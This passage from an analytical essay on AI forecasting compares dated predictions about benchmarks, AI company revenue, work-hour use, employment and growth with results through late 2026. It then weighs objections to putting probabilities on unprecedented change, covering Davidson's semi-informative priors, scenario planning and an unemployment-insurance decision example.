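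Todd's ranking of the groups has less support than his general point. Superforecasters did worst on AI in the 2022 tournament, but in LEAP they were close to the experts on FrontierMath and slightly ahead of them on METR's time horizon. They also expected the time horizon to reach eight hours two years sooner than the experts did.

He judges company leaders generously. He says you would have done well to expect their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months. At the slow end of that range, events take three times as long as predicted. A delay of a year may not matter much, but if delays grew in proportion to the length of the forecast, events that a leader predicted within two years could take six.

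The choice of questions also affects the result. Most of these forecasts are about mathematics and programming, where AI can check its own answers and has improved fastest. Forecasts about household robots or managing long projects might have turned out differently. People also tend to write questions about tests that AI still fails, and stop once it passes, so many benchmark questions are about tests where scores had plenty of room to rise.

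Benchmark scores also move together. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld follow those on the other tests in the AI Digest survey, perhaps because all the tests reflect one underlying level of capability. Todd's many examples could therefore be largely the same surprise counted several times.

The timing of his comparison also creates a bias. Most of these measures record the best result so far, which can only go up. A forecast for 2030 can therefore prove too low in 2026, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030. Suppose that, of 100 such forecasts, half will turn out too low and half too high. A count in 2026 might find 15 already too low and none too high, which would look like strong evidence that people were too cautious.

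Forecasts that have reached their deadlines avoid this problem, and most of them were still too low. The tournament's participants were too low on all four AI results, LEAP's experts were too low on FrontierMath for 2025, and even AI Digest's enthusiasts were far too low on two benchmarks and too high on only one. Todd is right that AI has recently outpaced most forecasts on the tests that people chose to ask about. There is less evidence on forecasts of general ability, most of which are not yet due. For example, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and its experts gave 9%.

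## How forecasts of economic impact have turned out so far

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than most forecasters expected, but economists still can't find a large effect of AI on national output or unemployment. The table below compares dated forecasts with the results available by early December 2026. Three of the forecasts are claims by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Unless otherwise noted, revenue figures are annualised, which means they scale a company's recent revenue up to a full year.

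| Forecaster | Made | Claim | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest's respondents | Early 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earn $16 billion | End of 2025 | Too low: $30.4 billion |
| AI Digest's respondents | Early 2025 | 2% of Americans call technology the country's biggest problem | End of 2025 | Too high: about 0.6% |
| LEAP's experts | Mid-2025 | AI assists with 4% of US work hours | End of 2025 | Too low: 5.7% |
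| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed: over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | The largest AI company earns $38 billion | September 2026 | Too low: about $65 billion |
| Superforecasters | 2025–26 | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion | End of 2026 | Pending, but above $100 billion by July |
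| Todd | 2025–26 | Leading AI companies earn $225 billion | End of 2026 | Pending |
| LEAP's experts | Late 2025 | Entry-level share of hiring at 15 large technology companies stays near 7% | End of 2026 | Pending |
| LEAP's experts | Mid-2025 | AI assists with 8% of US work hours | 2027 | Pending |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | 2025–26 | US growth averages 2.5% a year | 2025–2029 | Pending |
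| Amodei | May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Pending: 4.1% in October 2026 |

### Revenue

AI Digest's respondents were nearly right about most benchmarks in 2025 but expected AI companies to earn only about half as much revenue as they did. Epoch AI considered whether an outdated starting figure had misled them. The survey gave the companies' revenue as $4.7 billion, but it was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

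Even *AI 2027* underestimated the largest company's revenue. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year in September 2026, about 70% more than the scenario's $38 billion. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies is one of the few that may prove too high. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $105 billion by August, so they would have to more than double that by the end of the year. This remains possible, since their revenue most recently doubled in about four months.

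The two companies' figures aren't fully comparable. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that OpenAI counts only its own share of sales made through cloud platforms, while Anthropic counts the full price customers pay. This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI.

Annualised revenue can also differ greatly from what a company earns in a calendar year. On the prediction market Manifold (2025), people can bet on whether the leading company will earn more than $45 billion in 2026, as in *AI 2027*, counting all revenue from 1 January. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $9 billion at the start of the year, more than tripled in the first quarter and reached $65 billion by the end of July. If it stayed at that level for the rest of the year, Anthropic would earn only about $45 billion in 2026.

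Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, which may be more or less than what they gain from it. The entire generative AI market is also still only around one-thousandth of world output, according to You and Bye, so it could double again without visibly changing GDP.

### Use at work

LEAP's experts expected AI to assist with 4% of American work hours in 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Even so, they overestimated growth. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of 2%, so their forecast implied that AI use would double. From the revised starting figure of 4.1%, it rose by only 39%.

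The share would have to grow by about 18% a year from its 2025 level to reach the experts' forecast of 8% in 2027, and by 26% a year to reach their forecast of 18% in 2030. Traders in a small play-money market, Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, considered 5% to 10% the most likely range for 2027.

Many people use AI at work, but most use it for only a few tasks. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. The share of workers using it reaches half in only 40% of occupations, and for less than 3% of job tasks. The time savings are also modest. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that AI saved 2.2% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.6% a year earlier, based on workers' own estimates in surveys.

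Adoption by firms is rising steadily. Using the same Census Bureau question, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of firms would use AI by about early 2031. Like counts of chatbot users, this share does not measure how heavily AI is used.

### Claims by company leaders

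In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, two months after the twelve-month deadline. AI was very unlikely to be writing essentially all code elsewhere if it was not doing so at a leading AI company. Still, Claude's share at Anthropic had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so Amodei was right to expect rapid change.

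The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much more software people get. In results published by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Programmers still have to decide what to build, check the code and find users, which can limit the benefit of faster coding.

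In May 2025, Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The one-year mark has passed, but the forecast can't be proven wrong until May 2030. At 10% unemployment, about ten million more Americans would be out of work than in October 2026.

Amodei's claim will be hard to score even in 2030, because "could" does not give a probability. If he meant a 20% chance, low unemployment in 2030 would be the result he thought most likely, but if he meant 90%, low unemployment would make his forecast a serious error. High unemployment would not necessarily prove him right, since it can rise for reasons other than AI, as it did when it reached 10% after the 2008 financial crisis and went higher in the 2020 pandemic.

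Some claims have no deadline, such as OpenAI head Sam Altman's statement that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will appear "pretty soon". The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a version that can be scored, based on when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees will each report a value of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by the end of 2032 and a 5% chance by the end of 2027.

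### Two earlier automation forecasts

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 1985 they were still far from this. Simon expected people to keep working wherever they had a comparative advantage over machines, even if machines could do everything, so he did not predict mass unemployment. He was right that people would still have jobs, and the number of Americans in work rose from about 71 million in 1965 to 107 million in 1985.

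In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. High risk meant at least a 70% chance that automation would be technically possible, perhaps within "a decade or two". With the help of machine learning researchers, they judged whether 70 occupations could be automated, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations.

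About 161 million Americans had jobs in 2023, up from 144 million in 2013. The increase does not refute the forecast, because Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs machines could do, and firms may keep workers they could technically replace. The later end of their time range is also still seven years away.

Their finding that better-paid occupations were generally less at risk has held up less well. For generative AI, Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) finds instead that the lowest-paid occupations are the least exposed, because many involve manual work or personal services. Exposure peaks around the 80th to 90th percentiles of pay, where AI could do about half of the work, and then falls sharply among the highest earners.

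### Employment

The American labour market improved in 2026. The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month up to October, compared with 9,700 a month in 2025. Unemployment was only 4.1%. In 2025, trade policy discouraged hiring and lower immigration reduced the number of people looking for work, so much of that year's weakness had causes other than AI.

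Early employment figures can be badly wrong. In January 2026, The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026) gave job growth for 2025 as 584,000, but the monthly average reported later implies a total of only about 116,000. A forecast of 2025 job growth could therefore have looked wrong in January 2026 and right by the end of that year.

AI investment is creating some jobs. Factories added 101,000 workers in the first ten months of 2026 after cutting 113,000 in 2025, and construction firms added 95,000 after cutting 4,000. Spending on building data centres nearly doubled over the year to October, to an annual pace of $105 billion. These job gains come from building the equipment that runs AI, so they could disappear when construction slows, whatever happens to the jobs that AI can do.

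The strongest sign of harm is among young workers. In an August 2026 update to their study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than that of their peers, compared with 13% lower in the first version. They did not find widespread displacement across the labour market.

Those findings are compatible. If young workers in the most exposed occupations made up 2% of all employment, a 19% shortfall in their employment would be less than 0.4% of all jobs. That could be too small to notice in the national unemployment rate, especially if some of those affected found other work or stayed in education.

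The cause of the gap is less certain. The Danish study that found similar falls did not find them strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI. People with up to a year of experience made up 7% of new hires at 15 large technology companies, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some of LEAP's panelists blamed AI for this drop, while others blamed wider economic conditions. The median expert expects the share to stay close to 7% through 2040.

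### Growth and productivity

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) describes this as the fastest pace in three years, helped by AI investment. Business spending on equipment rose at an annual rate of almost 22%. But GDP includes data centre construction as it happens, even if the AI inside later turns out to be useless. Rapid growth during a building boom is therefore weak evidence that AI is making the rest of the economy more productive.

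One quarter is also weak evidence for or against the economists' forecast for 2025–2029, because three months of growth at an annual rate of 4.3% instead of 2% raises the five-year average by only about 0.1 percentage points.

The figure also depends on how statisticians measure software prices. The first estimate of growth was 3.4%. According to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because of new price data. If prices turn out to be lower than statisticians thought, the same spending must have bought more software, so measured growth rises.

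Productivity growth varies much more when measured by the quarter than over a full year. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an annualized rate of 3.6% for the third quarter, but output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year before. In the third quarter of 2025, the same two figures were 4.9% and 1.9%. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. AI can't explain all of the increase, because the later period began three years before the launch of ChatGPT.

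Data on time savings give a rough estimate of how much AI might have contributed to productivity growth. The share of work hours saved rose by about half a percentage point in a year. If workers turned all of that time into extra output, AI would account for at most about half a point of annual productivity growth, or roughly a quarter of the recent total. This estimate could be too low because it leaves out systems that work without an employee, such as automated customer service. It could also be too high because people may overestimate how much time they save or spend some of it on longer breaks.

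Even so, the 2.2% time saving that workers report is large compared with Acemoglu's estimate of a gain of at most 0.66% over ten years. Multiplying it by the 57% labour share he uses gives a gain of about 1.2% so far. If workers' estimates are accurate and they use the saved time productively, the gain from AI has already exceeded his ten-year estimate.

Workers' share of output has also fallen, to 53%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Forecasters would expect this if machines were replacing labour, but the share had been declining for many years before generative AI.

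### Why the lack of a large effect proves little

People who expect slow change and those who expect rapid change made mostly similar forecasts for 2026. Todd, who takes the possibility of early AGI seriously, expected most of the economy to continue as normal for a while. Even Bayesian Investor, who forecast explosive growth, did not expect AI's effects on the whole economy to become obvious before about 2030.

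The lack of a large economic effect by 2026 is weak evidence for the slow view over the fast view if both made that outcome likely. Suppose its probability was 99% under the slow view and 90% under the fast view. By Bayes' rule, someone who had considered the two views equally likely would now give the slow view a probability of about 52%. Only a forecaster who had predicted an obvious effect by now would have to revise their view substantially.

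Productivity gains can also come well after the investment that produces them. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) described one reason in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Firms often have to retrain staff and reorganise their work to benefit from a new technology, but official statistics mostly don't count these efforts as investment.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. The firm then assigns five of them to reorganise its work around AI, and annual output falls to $9.5 million. When they finish, all 100 employees produce $11 million a year. Measured productivity falls 5% and then rises almost 16%, because the statistics don't count the useful work the five did during the reorganisation. Plotted over time, measured productivity forms a J shape, with a dip followed by a larger rise.

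The J-curve explains how a successful technology might look disappointing at first, but an unsuccessful one would look the same during the dip. The J-curve therefore makes weak productivity figures less convincing as evidence against forecasts of rapid change, but it does not support those forecasts. Recent American data also show no obvious dip, although other causes of growth could be hiding one.

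Nobody can observe how much the economy would have grown without AI, either. Adding up AI investment would exaggerate AI's contribution, because firms would otherwise have spent some of that money on other things. Khaleej Times reports that strong demand is feeding inflation and that investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Higher rates make it more expensive to build houses or expand a factory, so some of the growth from data centres may be offset by slower growth elsewhere.

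### Figures that would separate the two views

The forecasts should diverge much more by 2030. The next table takes work hours and participation from the economists' survey, and growth and unemployment from the modest and extreme scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. The revenue figures assume that revenue either keeps tripling each year or slows to doubling.

| Measure | Slower change | Faster change | Latest figure |
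|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, August 2027 | $210 billion | $315 billion | $105 billion (August 2026) |
| Work hours assisted by AI, 2030 | 10% | 24% | 5.7% (end of 2025) |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 59.3% | About 62% |
| GDP growth over the year to early 2030 | 2.4% | 15.4% | 4.3% annual rate (third quarter of 2026) |
| Unemployment, early 2030 | 3.9% | 11.9% | 4.1% (October 2026) |

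Revenue will provide the earliest evidence, because new figures appear every few months. You and Bye calculate that if revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of the present world economy in about six years. They do not consider this a realistic forecast, but it means that either revenue growth will slow considerably or AI will transform the economy within that time. They suggest that growth in 2026 may be a temporary burst caused by better coding tools, like the 2023 burst caused by ChatGPT's launch. If revenue kept tripling after most programmers had adopted those tools, that would suggest AI was becoming valuable in other work.

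The share of work hours assisted by AI is useful because it could rule out slow adoption before 2030. From its 2025 level, the share needs to grow by only 12% a year to reach the economists' forecast of 10% by 2030, so that forecast may well be too low. It would have to grow by 33% a year to reach the 24% they expected if AI progressed rapidly. But a worker who asks AI to check an email and one who delegates a whole project can both report an hour of AI-assisted work, so time savings and finished products would be better evidence of impact.

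Productivity growth would be more informative than GDP growth while companies are still building data centres. A fall in AI investment could slow GDP even while firms were getting more from the AI they already had. If output per hour grew by 4% or more a year for several years, that would be hard to explain without a major new source of growth.

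## Objections to putting probabilities on unprecedented change

Governments will have to make some decisions about AI before its effects can be measured, and critics doubt that probabilities should guide those decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make this case about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, but argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating this one, and that a government must be able to justify limiting people's freedom. One of their examples is restricting the release of AI models for anyone to download, which would harm the people and companies that benefit from such models.

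### The basis for a probability

People usually justify a probability by counting similar cases, which together form a "reference class". A car insurer, for instance, uses the accident records of similar drivers. Forecasters of human extinction have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

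A reliable theory can make up for a lack of cases. Nobody has directly observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts. They can estimate how often a catastrophic one occurs by modeling how impacts become rarer as their energy rises. There is no comparable model of technological progress and how governments respond to it.

Without cases or a theory, forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates of the risk of extinction differ widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts gave a median 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter of the superforecasters gave practically zero, even though participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

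Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is almost no evidence of skill at judging rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never reports less than 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would get the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

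These numbers are too pessimistic because they are based on two people answering different questions. If both answer the same questions, luck affects them almost equally, and roughly a hundred thousand questions are enough under either rule. That is still far more than any person has answered. Short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament was also almost unrelated to estimates of long-term risk.

The argument is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of extinction, but a weaker reason for governments to reject restrictions on AI development, as Narayanan and Kapoor conclude they should. They add that such restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader of the essay objected that this is itself a confident claim about an unprecedented event. Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom, but this is a political principle and doesn't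 make catastrophe less likely.

### From extinction to growth and jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection doesn't cover forecasts of AI's economic impact, which they consider more achievable and more useful. They also think a government needs less proof to prepare for economic disruption than to restrict a technology.

Economic forecasters have decades of records on growth and unemployment. They can also correct their expectations along the way, since growth might rise to 3% before it reaches 5%. Forecasters of extinction have no such intermediate figures, although smaller disasters might provide some evidence.

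These advantages shrink as forecasts move further from past experience. The economists' forecast of 2.5% annual growth for 2025–2029 rests on a long record, but their 14% chance of rapid AI progress has no such basis, because AI has never surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks. No large economy has sustained explosive growth either, so forecasters have to estimate its probability mainly from growth models, whose results vary greatly with their assumptions.

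The middle half of economists' probabilities for rapid progress covered only a threefold range, while forecasters' estimates for extinction differed more than a hundredfold. The economists' closer agreement doesn't prove they are right, because they may share a mistake, and dividing the future into three scenarios may have pulled their answers together.

A precisely defined question can also be easy to resolve but reveal little about AI's impact. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, on a question that defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought such exams were a poor guide to whether AI would replace workers.

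### How the comparison determines the probability

Even where past cases exist, forecasters have to decide which ones to count. Suppose someone wants a starting probability, before they consider how AI works, that it will make long-run growth several times faster by 2100. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a record into a probability. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so *s* successes in *n* attempts give

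(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The next table applies the rule to three comparisons and shows the result of counting past changes in growth differently. The figure of 10,000 inventions is made up.

| What AI is compared with | Record | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | One technology, no lasting change in growth | 33% |
| All technologies | Two lasting changes from 10,000 inventions | 0.03% |
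| Past changes in long-run growth, by calendar year | Two in about 12,000 years | 2% by 2100 |
| Past changes in long-run growth, by technological progress | About 1 in 130 for a recent year | At most 43% by 2100 |

People usually cite electricity as a reason to expect modest change. Davidson noted in his report on explosive growth that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, a period that includes the spread of electricity. But one technology's failure to speed up growth is weak evidence, so Laplace's rule of succession still gives a probability of one third that the next technology will do so. Counting cars and computers as two more failures lowers the probability to 20%.

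The two lasting changes in the table are the beginning of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. If every year counts equally, the chance of such a change in any given year is very low. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, assumed instead that this chance is proportional to the year's technological progress. Because progress is now much faster than in ancient times, the same two events imply a far higher chance for a modern year. The 43% is a maximum for AI, since some other technology could cause the next change.

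Open Philanthropy describes a third, even more dramatic treatment of this history, in which David Roodman fitted an accelerating curve to 12,000 years of economic output. In 2021, his model projected explosive growth in only a couple of decades.

The highest probability in the table is more than a thousand times the lowest, and no statistical rule determines which comparison is right. A forecaster who expects AI to do the work of researchers will think it is more like the Industrial Revolution than an ordinary invention. Their starting probability then already reflects much of the argument about AI, although they were supposed to choose it before considering that argument.

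### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In his report on priors, Davidson tried to make such choices openly. A prior is a probability someone holds before considering a given body of evidence. He estimated one for AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year, this person learned only how many researchers and how much computing power the field used, and that it had not yet built AGI.

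By the end of 2020, the field had failed for 64 years, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejected this answer because the rule also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Counting months instead of years would raise the ten-year chance to 99% without any change in the research.

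He replaced the 50% with a more plausible first-year chance, 1/*N*. After *n* years of failure, the chance for the next year falls to 1/(*N* + *n*), and the chance of success within the next *m* years is

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

If the first-year chance is 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%. Davidson used four reference classes to choose *N*:

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
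|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tries to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9% |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% |

The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considered them the least relevant. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies and listed 11 successful examples, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out projects that failed, and he tried to allow for this in his cautious estimate. He called all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure.

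Davidson then measured effort in researchers' working years and in computing power. Both were growing quickly, so these measures gave many more "attempts" before 2036 than counting calendar years did. The central estimate rose to 8% using researcher-years and 15% using computing power. He combined the three versions, gave a 10% weight to AGI being impossible, and got an overall estimate of 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%.

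The method does show that past failure is weaker evidence than it may seem. With a first-year chance of 1/300, 64 years without AGI lower the yearly chance only to 1/364. In this framework, someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Its main weakness is that it deliberately ignores how close AI is to AGI. The estimate falls every year that AGI does not arrive, however much AI improves. If there is still no AGI at the end of 2026, the calendar-year version will give only a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036. LEAP's experts, who could take recent progress into account, gave about a 20% chance by 2039 under a similar definition.

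Davidson partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because a critic can see and change each assumption in his method. But he weighted the different versions by intuition, and the highest figure in his range is 18 times the lowest.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Some governments and international organisations avoid these choices by describing several futures and giving none of them a probability. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, wrote four scenarios for the OECD, with input from the writing team of the International AI Safety Report:

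- **Progress stalls.** AI stays at about its 2025 level. It can quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but it makes mistakes and needs a lot of help.
- **Progress slows.** AI is a useful assistant that can do clearly defined tasks lasting hours or days.
- **Progress continues.** AI can do many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month, with only general direction.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, while robots still lag behind in most physical work.

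Hobbs and colleagues reviewed evidence up to October 2025 and concluded that it could not rule out any of the four scenarios. But when they asked experts what they expected by 2030, the answers matched the two middle scenarios. The experts were very uncertain and considered a wide range of outcomes plausible, but a policymaker who knows only that all four scenarios are "plausible" would not know that the experts thought some were more likely than others.

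The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British policymakers five scenarios without likelihoods. For its first set, in 2023, the office began with 32 combinations of extreme outcomes and removed the implausible ones. Experts then voted for the most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. This is a sensible way to test policies against very different conditions, but it means that the number of scenarios of each kind is not evidence of how likely that kind of future is.

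Planners who leave out probabilities can start work without waiting for experts to agree, and they are less likely to ignore an unwelcome future because it was given a low probability. Sarma and colleagues compare this approach with military planning for a conflict over Taiwan, which governments prepare for even if they think it unlikely. They recommend using AI forecasts in the same way, to identify futures that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for.

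Scenarios without probabilities are hard to use when a government has to choose how much to spend on each one. Research on partition dependence suggests that people who see four unweighted scenarios may drift towards treating each as a 25% chance. Without probabilities, it is also hard to take account of new evidence. For example, the jump in FrontierMath scores during 2026 counts against a stall, but a planner who had never assigned a probability to a stall could not say how far to lower it.

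As a compromise, a forecaster can give a range of probabilities. A 7% to 20% chance of rapid progress, for example, is more informative than "plausible" and implies less precision than 14%. If the same choice is best throughout the range, the decision-maker doesn't need a more exact figure.

### A decision about unemployment insurance

Suppose the American government is considering whether to prepare its unemployment insurance for rapid AI progress, which surveyed economists give a 14% chance. In that scenario, the economists expect unemployment to rise from 4% to 6% by 2030, according to a summary of the survey (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). In a labour force of about 170 million, that would be 3.4 million more people out of work.

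If better computer systems and more staff made each of these people $10,000 better off, after subtracting the cost of their benefits, the total gain would be $34 billion. The government should spend at most 14% of that amount, or $4.8 billion, if the preparations were useless in every other scenario. At the economists' lower and upper quartiles of 6.7% and 20%, the limits would be $2.3 billion and $6.8 billion.

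Defenders of probabilities argue that every choice implies a judgement about how likely the outcomes are, even if nobody states it. If preparations cost $4 billion and would bring a gain of $34 billion under rapid progress, they are worthwhile only when the chance of rapid progress is above about 12%. A government that accepts those figures and still refuses to pay is acting as if the chance were lower. If it thinks the gain would be only $20 billion, it could refuse even at 14%. The refusal alone therefore doesn't reveal the government's probability, but the government still has to judge how likely rapid progress is, even if it doesn't state a number.

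Stating numbers also helps people see where they disagree. Two officials may both give rapid progress a 14% chance, while one expects 6% unemployment and the other expects the 11.9% in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. The first would spend up to $4.8 billion and the second about $19 billion. They agree on how likely rapid progress is but disagree about its effect on jobs, the pattern Karger and colleagues found among economists. If both had called rapid progress "plausible" without giving numbers, they might have argued about its likelihood instead of its effect on jobs.

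Another defence is that people can check probabilities against events. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities let people track who forecasts AI progress accurately. This helps little with the insurance decision, because the 14% won't be scored until after 2030, when the government will already have spent the money. The unemployment forecast will be scored only if progress is rapid. Scores on earlier questions can still help the government decide whose forecasts to use in later budgets.

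Policymakers can also test a policy across a range of weights. The $4 billion programme is worthwhile at a 20% chance but not at 6.7%, so the decision depends on a disagreement that economists have not settled. A policy that automatically extends benefits whenever unemployment passes 5% would be worthwhile at any chance above about 1.5%, if it cost $100 million to set up and brought a fifth of the programme's gain. It would also help in an ordinary recession, so it meets Narayanan and Kapoor's standard that policies should suit a range of risk estimates and be useful even if the risk is negligible.

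Unemployment insurance is a relatively easy case because it reduces the harm from rapid progress without changing how likely that progress is, whereas a restriction on AI development is meant to change the likelihood. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance. A government considering a restriction would need at least two probabilities, one with the restriction and one without.

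An automatic trigger also works only if help can come after the harm begins. The government can support people after they lose their jobs, though a very sudden rise in unemployment might overwhelm the system. It can't wait for extinction before acting, so it has to base decisions about that risk on an uncertain estimate or on a principle about how much caution people owe one another.
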